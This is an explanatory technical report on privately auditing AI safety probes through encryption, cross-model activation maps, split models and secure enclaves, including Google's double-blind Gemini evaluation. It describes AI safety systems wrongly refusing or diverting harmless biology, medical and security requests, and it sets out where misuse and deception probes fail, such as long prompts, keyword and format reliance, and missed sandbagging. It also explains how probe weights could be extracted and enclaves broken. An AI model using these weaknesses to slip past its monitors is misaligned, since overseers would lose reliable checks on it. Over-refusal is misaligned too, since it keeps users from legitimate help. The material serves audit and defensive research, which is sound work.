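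Oldfield and colleagues tested these probes on harmful prompts with four language models. For some models and categories of harm, the extra terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. They also tried computing the extra terms only when the linear score was unclear. An auditor could likewise send the 4 GiB only for conversations with unclear linear scores, but it would have to see those scores first.

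### What Google gained from the harder designs

A lab could make audits easier by deploying a plain linear probe, but Google's results show how much worse such a probe might perform. Kramár and colleagues trained the following four probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security discussions |
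|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |

The probe in the first row is fully compatible with additive encryption, but it missed almost every attack in long prompts. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. The mean score is 2 in a prompt with 200 tokens, but −0.9993 in a prompt with 900,000 tokens, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Taking the highest moving average avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt is then more likely to score high by chance.

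Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Their results don't prove that every linear probe fails on long prompts, because they did not test probes that, like Anthropic's, read all layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that both the extra layers and the smoothing during training made a large difference.

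### Sparse features and decision trees

Rakuten's probe starts with a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation into a much longer vector with only a few non-zero entries. Each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. The probe then works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the activation, which has 4,096 entries, by a matrix to get 32,768 numbers.
2. It keeps the largest of these numbers and sets the others to 0.
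3. It passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether the token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Only the first step works with additive encryption, because each of the 32,768 numbers is a weighted sum. The second step requires finding which hidden numbers are largest. The third is a series of many yes-or-no tests, such as whether feature 4,071 is above 0.3, and each result determines the next test.

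Rakuten could avoid part of the problem by publishing the autoencoder and keeping only the classifier secret. This might be acceptable because Goodfire trained the autoencoder on general text, without examples of what counts as personal information. The client would then do the first two steps in plaintext. If the classifier were a logistic regression, which Goodfire also tried, the third step would be a single weighted sum, similar to Pretzel's spam filter, where the client processes only the few words that occur in an email. The random forest performed better, but it would need a protocol that hides both the questions in its decision trees and the answers.

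In another respect, Rakuten's probe is the easiest of the three to audit. Llama 3.1 8B is openly available, so the client can compute the activations on its own machine, which it can't do for Gemini or Claude.

### When a second model makes the decision

An encrypted audit of Anthropic's probe would cover only the first stage of the system, because the second stage is a language model that reads the text and would be impractical to evaluate under encryption. For an escalated exchange, the system computes the final score as 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this arrangement lets the probe raise more false alarms without annoying users, because a suspicious exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. Together the two stages add only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

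The audit would still set limits on the whole system's error rates. The system refuses only exchanges that the probe has escalated, so the probe's false-positive rate is an upper limit on the share of harmless exchanges that the system refuses. The actual share can be far lower. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring the traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one escalated exchange in 110.

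The result is more useful for missed targets, because a dangerous exchange that the probe doesn't escalate gets past the whole system. If the probe escalates 80% of an auditor's target conversations, the system's recall on those conversations can't be higher than 80%, however good the second classifier is.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and defers the rest to a language model. When the probe deferred 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. An auditor could count all three outcomes in such a system. If the probe flagged 5 of 1,000 harmless prompts and deferred 80, the whole system's false-positive rate would be between 0.5% and 8.5%.

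### What private conversations could reveal

The labs already test their probes on some real conversations. Kramár and colleagues used samples of Google's traffic with personal details removed, and Anthropic measured its flag rate on its own users' conversations. But an average over all users can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose hospitals send 0.5% of the traffic and the system refuses 5% of their harmless requests. Those refusals would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate, so they could easily go unnoticed in a total of 0.05%.

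Scientists may be one such group, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. Security professionals may be another. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as much weight as false alarms on harmless security questions. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.71% of short security questions that only looked like attacks. A security company could use an audit to find out which rate is closer to its own.

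Medical questions have already caused false alarms on a large scale. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier, possibly not a probe, that sent almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, to a weaker model when Claude Fable 5 launched. Anthropic had knowingly accepted the false alarms to launch early, and an update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85%. An audit with hospital conversations could have measured how often the problem affected clinical work before and after the update, although it would not have discovered the problem.

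Private files are also often long. A patient's full record or the documents in a lawsuit can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Google's averaging probe failed on inputs that long. However, a hospital's files probably contain few real attacks, so they are mainly useful for measuring false alarms. To measure recall, the auditor could insert known attack requests into the files, as Kramár and colleagues did at the beginning, near the end and at the very end of long collections of code.

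The Rakuten project shows why results on synthetic data may not carry over to real data. Goodfire trained its probes only on synthetic messages, to avoid using customers' personal information, and had no access to Rakuten's production data. On real messages, probes that read raw activations lost much more recall than probes that read sparse features. Rakuten deployed the sparse-feature probes, which reached an F1 score (a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 96%. The same language model reached only 51% when asked directly to find the personal information.

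Probes can also rely on particular words instead of intent. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Guessing would give 0.5, so some of the drop may come from how the researchers removed the words, and ordinary rewording might have a smaller effect. But a probe that depends on such words would be a particular problem for toxicologists or criminal lawyers, who use them every day.

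Format can mislead a probe in the same way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. The probes responded mostly to the structured format of benchmark questions and did not generalise to free-form prompts. A lab that tests its probes on benchmarks could miss this problem, but testing them on notes written by doctors or lawyers would reveal it.

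### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Probes for deception face the same problem, although none of the three deployed systems uses one. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and others as evidence that linear probes can detect deceptive intent. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) later tested trained probes on three new datasets and found large differences between kinds of deception. The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

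The activations still contained the information the probes needed. When the researchers trained new probes directly on the three datasets, using only 100 directions of the activation space, the AUROC rose to 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. So the original probes had learned weights that did not suit the new data. If a probe scores poorly in an audit, the lab may therefore need to retrain it on more varied examples rather than build a more complicated one.

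Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance. A single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and use matching probes. An auditor would then have to test each probe on the kind of conversation it is meant for.

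The detection rate also depends on the threshold. The probe in *AgentDecept* that missed most falsifying runs at a 1% false-positive rate caught 56.8% of them at 2%. Its activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which reread what Gemini agents had written. A combined detector for a broader set of deceptive behaviour had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 35.9% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate.

An auditor who saw only flags would notice the low recall in both cases, but could not tell whether the threshold or the weights caused it. A different threshold could help the *AgentDecept* probe considerably, but no threshold would make a probe with an AUROC of 0.606 reliable. To tell which problem a probe has, the auditor needs the scores or the flags at several thresholds, and the lab has to accept that either would reveal more about its weights.

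## Getting the activation without showing the data: linear alignment between models

Every exchange so far begins with the client encrypting an activation. The client has to get this activation without sending its text unencrypted to the lab's model, or the encryption protects nothing.

The client could run the model itself if the weights are public, or let a different model stand in for it. It could also run part of the model, or have the lab run all of it on encrypted text. (The lab could run it inside a secure enclave too, but this requires trust in the hardware.)

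### When the client can run the model

For a probe on a public model, such as Rakuten's, the client only has to know the exact version of the model, the layer, and how the lab formats a conversation.

A company might also fine-tune a public model and keep the result secret. The client could then run the public original and hope that the probe still works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four public base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. *Represented but misread* (2026) also reports that probes for authorship lose little performance when moved between the base and final versions of a model.

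The audit would need transfer in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model back to the base. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests this with probes for harmful responses, and their AUROC on the base models was only 0.717 for Mistral and 0.700 for Llama. On the chat models, similar probes reached 0.958 and 1.000, even at a layer chosen for the other model. According to the paper, the signal partly exists before safety training, which then amplifies it. If so, the base model is a poor substitute for the chat model when testing the kind of probe an auditor cares about.

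A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee stable error rates either. Tsatsos tested the probes on 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. If a new model raises every score by 2, the AUROC stays the same, but many harmless items may cross the threshold. A false-alarm rate measured on the base model could therefore be far from the deployed model's rate.

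### Mapping one model's activations into another's

If the client can't download any version of the provider's model, it can use a different model, as Gorbett and Jana (2026) proposed. Independently trained models often arrange texts in similar ways, apart from a change of coordinates. If that change is roughly linear, the client can run its own model, convert its activations into the provider's coordinates and encrypt them.

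Suppose two public sentences have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the client's model, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the lab's. The linear map that fits both pairs turns (a, b) into (−b, a). A private text with activation (3, 2) in the client's model then maps to (−2, 3). If the lab's probe has weights (2, 5), the text's score is −4 + 15 = 11, obtained without the lab ever running its model on the text.

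Real models need thousands of sentences, and no map fits them all exactly. Let C be the table of the client's vectors for the public texts, one row per text, and L the table of the lab's vectors for the same texts. Gorbett and Jana use ridge regression, which gives the map

W = (CᵀC + λI)⁻¹ CᵀL

where λ is a small number that keeps the entries of W from growing too large. To protect the client's model as well, the client encrypts C, the lab multiplies it by its own L, and the client decrypts CᵀL and computes W. The lab knows L in plain text, so additive encryption would be enough for this step too. But a malicious client could submit a table that picks out single texts instead of C, and so read the lab's activations for as many texts as C has columns.

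After that, scoring works as in the protocol of Joye and Petitcolas. Gorbett and Jana used the CKKS scheme, which fits up to 4,096 numbers into one ciphertext at their settings. Each item took less than a second, including running the client's own model, and used less than 1 MB of traffic. They compared this with systems that encrypt a whole BERT model (a small language model from 2018), which took 18 seconds to over a minute but protect far more of the computation.

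The encryption worked well, but the linear map between the models was less reliable. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier built for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small when the client ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model instead. The public texts came from Wikipedia and film reviews.

| Task | OpenAI's own vectors | Mapped, public texts only | Mapped, plus 128 task examples | New classifier from the 128 examples alone |
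|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 96.4% | 58.4% | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Topic of encyclopedia entry (DBpedia) | 99.1% | 66.7% | 95.8% | 83.4% |
| Topic of news story (AG News) | 92.7% | 79.7% | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 62.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 61.9% |

On the first two tasks, a map made from public texts lost more than 30 percentage points. An auditor could not use such a map to tell whether a probe's false-positive rate is 1% or 3%. Adding 128 of the provider's private examples helped a lot, but the client then sees those examples. On two of the tasks, the client could do almost as well by training its own classifier on them.

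In some of the other tests, the client's model ran on OpenAI's or Cohere's servers. A real client would have to use a model it can download, because otherwise it would be showing its data to another company.

### From the first version to the revised one

The revised version of the paper drops the encryption and looks more closely at which layers the map works for. Gorbett and Jana mapped one model's activations into another and used the second model's output stage to turn them into text. The text was sometimes coherent, but only when the activations came from the last one or two layers. Accuracy was 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth.

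That would be a problem for an audit, since Google's and Rakuten's probes read layers nearer the middle. Mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one also worked much better than the reverse. A hospital that wants to imitate Gemini with an 8-billion-parameter model needs to map from the weaker model to the stronger one.

But generating text is a much harder test of the mapping than running a linear probe. The output stage has to pick the right token out of tens of thousands, so the mapped vector must be accurate in many directions at once. A linear probe uses only one direction, w, and errors at right angles to w don't change the score. The 0% result therefore doesn't settle whether a probe would work on mapped activations.

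### Probes that move between unrelated models

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested how probes transfer between six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families, which makes 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained probes on one model at 60% of its depth, ran 600 neutral sentences through both models to fit a map between them, and tried the probes on the other model without using any labels from it.

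Their map is a rotation, which changes the direction of vectors but not their lengths or the angles between them. They compared two ways of training the probe: logistic regression, and a simpler method that takes the average activation of the targets minus the average activation of the rest as the weight vector. The AUROC values for the first 12 pairs were:

| What the probe detects | Difference of averages, own model | Difference of averages, transferred | Logistic regression, transferred |
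|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogue (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompts among safe ones with alarming words (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| Truth of a statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Difficulty of a maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |
| Whether the model gives in to a user's bias | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

So probes do transfer from the middle of one model to the middle of another, even when the transferred weights don't closely match the native probe's. On the maths problems, the two weight vectors had a cosine of only about 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction), but the transferred probe kept about 95% of the native probe's advantage over guessing.

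Ridge regression, Gorbett and Jana's method, matched the neutral sentences better than the rotation did but transferred probes worse. In a test with 20,000 sentences, a quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variation. Ridge regression fits those directions well and shrinks the others, which held nearly 40% of the maths probe's weight. A client that chose its map by how well it fits public sentences would therefore choose the one that transfers probes worse.

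Replacing the 600 encyclopedia sentences with a mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages also raised the AUROC for prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) from 0.781 to 0.887 on an unfamiliar test set. Sentences from the tested domain helped further. A hospital can't use its own records for this, because the lab would have to run them through its model, but published case reports might work.

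Other tests of transfer between models are less clear. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.933 for deception probes moved between model families, but describes the result as partly entangled with the structure of the prompts. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a tiny model to a slightly larger one worked on most datasets, but needed retraining on code and on different languages. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports cosines below 0.02 between the probe weights of four model families. This only confirms that the client needs a map between the models, and isn't evidence against transfer. The weights are in four unrelated coordinate systems, and two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

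### What an audit through a stand-in would measure

The last row of Alpman and Altun's table matters most for deception probes. Whether a model gives in to a user depends on the model, unlike whether a prompt is dangerous. On prompts that pushed against the model's own answer, 98.3% of the drop came from the two models behaving differently, and almost none from the linear map. A probe for deception by the lab's model has the same problem, because the client's model may have no intention to deceive, in which case its activations can't reflect one.

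For misuse probes, the main concern is the error rate. With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe prompts, transferred difference-of-averages probes caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, close to the 86.0% for probes trained on the model itself. Transferred logistic probes caught only 50.7%. An audit must use the probe weights the lab deploys, which often come from logistic regression. If an audit measured 50% recall, the auditor couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from the map between models.

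The lab can simplify the exchange by applying the map to the probe instead of the activation. If the client agrees to use a public model, the lab can run that model on the public sentences, fit the map and use it to convert the probe's weights. In the toy example, the weights (2, 5) become (5, −2). The client sends its activation (3, 2) unmapped, and the score is still 15 − 4 = 11. The client never sees any of the lab's activations. This version also makes it clear that the audit measures a probe on the public model, which stands in for the deployed one.

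The lab and the auditor could check the substitute on public conversations by comparing its flags with the deployed probe's. Suppose the substitute disagrees with the deployed probe on 2% of harmless public conversations and flags 3% of harmless private ones. If they disagree equally often on private data, the deployed probe's false-positive rate there is between 1% and 5%. That range is probably too wide to certify a probe, but it would expose one that flags 20% of a hospital's conversations. The assumption of equal disagreement is weakest for the most interesting data. Alpman and Altun did not test medical or legal text, and their transferred prompt-injection probes dropped to an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76 on documents of 4,000 tokens.

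A substitute is also easier to copy. A map fitted to 600 sentences covers at most 599 directions, so the scores depend on at most 600 unknown numbers. A client that receives 600 raw scores can predict the rest, although it learns nothing about the deployed probe's weights outside those directions.

### Splitting the model, and what activations give away

The lab could give the client the early layers of its real model instead of a substitute, and keep the later layers. The client would run the early layers on its own machine and send only the resulting activations.

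If the client sends the activations unencrypted, the lab can recover the text from them. In a typical language model, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The lab also has the early layers, so it can run every possible first token through them and keep the one whose activation matches, then do the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes at most 128 million trials. At 20,000 trials per second, a reasonable guess for a small model on one graphics processor, this would take under two hours.

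An average over all tokens is harder to reverse, because the lab can't work through it one token at a time. The lab can still test a guess, such as whether the client's text is a particular document it already has. It could also train a model on millions of its own texts to reconstruct a text from its average. The average has enough capacity to encode the text, since 4,096 numbers of 16 bits hold 65,536 bits, while 1,000 tokens from this vocabulary need at most about 17,000. It is less certain how accurate such a model would be on long conversations, but a client with medical records shouldn't rely on it failing. The client has to encrypt the average as carefully as it would the text.

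Activations also reveal a lot about the model. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post that proposes encrypted evaluations of AI models, argues that a model's internals are much more sensitive for its owner than its outputs are, because they make the model easier to replicate. An audit with 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each produces 1,000 one-bit flags, while the activations from a single layer for the same conversations come to about 8 GB, at d = 4096 and 16 bits per entry. A competitor could train its own model to imitate those activations.

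Folkerts and Tsoutsos, in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, showed that splitting a model between user and server may not protect the server's weights. They attacked a demonstration from the encryption library ConcreteML, in which the user runs almost all of the small language model GPT-2 and the server keeps one attention head, which it computes on encrypted inputs to return an encrypted result. They sent random inputs, decrypted the results and trained a copy of the head on them. About 1,000 queries produced a close copy, with a mean squared error of 0.0020, and many more queries reduced the error only to 0.0018. The head has three tables of 768 × 64 weights, or 147,456 weights in total, and each reply contains 8 × 64 = 512 numbers. So 1,000 replies contain 512,000 numbers, more than three for each secret weight.

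A probe audit could avoid this attack by returning only a score or a flag, but splitting the model is still unattractive because the client needs half of the model to compute the input of a probe halfway up. For Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer, the client would need the whole model. If the lab gives the client fewer layers, somebody has to compute the missing ones on encrypted data.

### Running the whole model on encrypted text

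The lab could also compute everything under encryption, from the first layer to the probe. The client encrypts its text, and the lab runs the model and probe on the encrypted text and returns an encrypted score. No substitute is needed, and the client never sees an activation. This requires fully homomorphic encryption because a language model multiplies encrypted values by each other. The lab could also use this encryption to return only the flag, with an approximate comparison like the one in Min and colleagues' guardrail.

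The time needed to run a language model on encrypted data has fallen quickly. In 2025, THOR took about 10 minutes to run BERT on one A100 graphics processor. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that ran Llama 3 8B, a model more than 70 times as large, on 128 encrypted tokens in 366.4 seconds on one H100. In November, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *TurboFHE* that a similar computation took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. They also cut the time for BERT on an A100 to 24.6 seconds.

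Without encryption, the same pass through Llama 3 8B takes roughly 10 milliseconds, so encryption still makes it about 10,000 times slower. That is too slow for a chat service but acceptable for an audit. At 94.5 seconds each, 1,000 conversations of 128 tokens would take about 26 hours on one H100. Auditing a probe at layer 12 of 32 would take less than half that time, since the lab can stop the pass at that layer.

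Conversations are usually longer, and the leading models are presumably much larger. If the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens would take about 205 hours on one H100. A model with 400 billion parameters, 50 times as many, might take about 10,000 hours and cost around $30,000 at $3 per hour. A company could afford this for a yearly audit. These extrapolations are optimistic because part of the work grows with the square of the length. A patient record of 100,000 tokens would take at least 20 hours even with the small model. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. A lab that can't see the tokens would have to run them all, or find another way to hide which sub-networks each token uses.

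These times also cover only reading a text. If the client has prompts but no replies, the model has to write the replies under encryption, one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama 3 8B, so a 500-token reply would take more than 13 hours. To audit a probe that monitors replies, the client would need existing transcripts.

Fan and colleagues treat the model's weights as public and protect only the client's input. A lab with a secret model would have to add protection to the encrypted reply, as it would with the simpler lattice schemes. It would also have to check that the approximations needed for encrypted arithmetic don't move too many scores across the threshold.

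Secure multi-party computation is the main cryptographic alternative. The lab and the client, sometimes with additional servers, compute jointly on secret pieces of the data. Fan and colleagues note that such systems can protect both the input and the model, but need constant communication, and that their security can depend on some parties not colluding. Published speeds vary widely. *FESC* (2026) cites PUMA, which has an advertised time of five minutes per token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites PermLLM, a 2024 system with an advertised time of 3 seconds per token over a long-distance network. These figures rest on different models and security assumptions, so they don't show which method would need fewer resources for an audit.

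### When the lab already has the conversations

Hiding the data from the lab makes sense only if the lab hasn't already seen it. But a deployed probe runs on people's conversations with the lab's model, which the lab's servers process in plain text. If a hospital already uses Claude, encrypting last month's conversations for an audit only hides what Anthropic could have seen at the time, although a contract may have forbidden Anthropic to keep them.

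The encrypted exchange is therefore most useful for people who have not yet sent their data. A hospital might want to know, before it signs a contract, how often a probe would flag its work, and an auditor might want to keep its test set secret.

Conversations that the lab already has must be kept secret from the auditor. The lab can run its own model and probe on them without encryption, so it needs neither a substitute model nor encrypted inference. But it lacks a reliable label for each conversation, and the auditor can't provide one without reading the conversation.

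Users could provide the labels, and additive encryption could keep these private too. Each user marks a conversation 1 if it was harmless and 0 if it was not, and encrypts the mark under the auditor's public key. The lab adds up all the encrypted marks, and separately adds up the marks for the conversations its probe flagged. It re-randomises both totals and sends them to the auditor. Suppose four users send 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the probe flagged the first and third conversations. The auditor decrypts the totals 3 and 1, so the probe flagged one of three harmless conversations. The auditor learns this without seeing any conversation, and the lab doesn't see which users marked theirs harmful.

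This calculation is tiny compared with encrypted inference, but its result depends on both sides being honest. People who asked for help with an attack have a reason to mark their conversation as harmless, which would make the probe look worse than it is. The lab has a reason to leave out some of its false alarms, and the auditor can't tell from two totals whether it did.

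## The hardware alternative: the double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

The methods described so far all hide the client's text mathematically, but each is slow, restricts the probe or uses a stand-in for the lab's model. A secure enclave avoids all three problems. Both sides load their secrets into a sealed region of a processor, which runs the lab's real model on the client's real text and releases only what they have agreed to release.

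*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model in this way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered secret test prompts inside an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided the program that coordinated the two sides. The first evaluator, the AI auditing institute AVERI, used prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The second, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own.

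### Attestation

The owner of a rented computer could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and return false results. An enclave addresses the first risk by encrypting everything it holds in main memory with a key that the chip creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. It addresses the second through attestation, in which the chip signs a report on the software it is running.

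The signature is hard to fake because the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The signed report contains these hashes.

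Before sending any data, the client checks that the signature is valid, that the report contains a random number the client just supplied (which rules out an old report), and that the hashes match the software it expects. The client can compute the expected hashes by compiling the published source code itself, but only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Without a reproducible build, a matching hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program but doesn't identify that program.

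Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, stresses that attestation can show that the approved model processed the unaltered input, but not that the model's decision was good. Attestation also doesn't make the program safe. If the approved program copies its input to an outside server, the attestation report will still be valid.

### From one user to two

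An ordinary enclave protects a customer from the cloud company, but a lab and an evaluator also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this mutual protection with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires start an enclave with a short public program that accepts both balances, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the attestation report before sending their balances.

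In an AI evaluation, letting each side read the whole program would reveal the model's architecture and might reveal the evaluator's methods. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out passages of code. A software tool checks that the hidden passages call only functions from an agreed list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

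The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The lab gathers its model weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its test items and evaluation code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or dataset for the other to develop against.
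5. Each side uploads its code and private material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out passages, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

### What happened in the trial

The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's enclave technology. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in that country.

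Under the general scheme, the evaluator receives only aggregate results, but in the trial AVERI received the model's full answers, which its staff decrypted and graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and neither evaluator saw the weights. The paper describes the set-up but doesn't give the model's scores. Its figure for the extra computing time, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and was not measured in the trial.

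Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of their scheme. Google's model depends on proprietary code, and rewriting it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code could not be inspected and was not restricted to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The enclave's operating system is open source and has published hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild it exactly because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

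These gaps all weaken the evaluators' protection but not Google's. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier describes enclaves as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. In this trial, though, Google ran the machines, owned the model and helped verify the attestation. The arrangement protected the evaluators well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data. It protected them less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts, although nothing suggests that Google made one.

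### The 2024 pilot

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report an earlier test of the software, a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave combined an H100 with an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud, so neither Anthropic nor the institute ran the machine.

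The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest went into writing the joint computation and agreeing to it. According to the paper on the Gemini trial, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck two years later. An auditor planning to use an enclave should therefore allow more time for lawyers and security staff than for computing.

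In the pilot, the evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a lab with a proprietary model would not accept. The 2026 trial solved this for Google by leaving some of its code uninspected, but the evaluators then could not be sure that the code kept their prompts from leaking.

### Auditing a probe in an enclave

The trial evaluated the model's answers, but the same procedure would suit an audit of its probes. The lab would upload its probe and threshold along with the model, and the client would upload labelled conversations. The program would run the model, apply the probe, compare the flags with the labels and release two totals, one for recall and one for the false-positive rate.

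Since the enclave runs the deployed model, the client doesn't need a stand-in or a map between models. The probe can have any architecture, including attention heads, maximums over tokens and random forests. The program could also run the second classifier in Anthropic's system and measure the error rates of the two stages together, which additive encryption can't do. If the client has only prompts, the model can generate the replies inside the enclave.

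An enclave also prevents the malicious client's most efficient attack. Under additive encryption, a client can submit huge invented coordinates and read 127 weights from one score. In an enclave, the client submits text and the lab's model computes the activation. A client could still write texts designed to locate the probe's boundary, but it would learn only the totals.

The closest practical test, described in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), captured activations, which are a probe's input. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 processors. Copying out the activations as the model ran took 33.4% longer in the enclave than outside it, while ordinary use took only 6.7% longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclave service Pour Demain used,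 so they have an interest in reporting low figures.

Most of the difference comes from how the activations are copied. A graphics processor normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, so it needs few instructions from the main processor. The copying tool has to switch off these recordings, so the two processors exchange many more messages, and the enclave encrypts every one. In one test, switching off the recordings raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds without an enclave, and adding the enclave raised it to 2.114 seconds. A lab's production probe may avoid much of this slowdown if it already runs in the recorded sequence.

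Even the higher overhead is far smaller than that of homomorphic encryption. An 8-billion-parameter model can read 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens in a little over a minute on one H100, or under two minutes if an enclave adds a third to the time. The same audit would take about 205 hours under full encryption.

### What the chip makers do and don't protect

This faster method requires trusting the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break an enclave. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that someone with access to the machine can sometimes break one without the chip maker's help.

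The Hacker News (2025) reports an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's enclaves encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore collect ciphertexts whose contents they know and look for matches. Paillier encryption prevents such matching with its random mask. The researchers extracted attestation keys, which let them run a program on an unprotected machine and still pass attestation. They also used the keys to defeat the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors.

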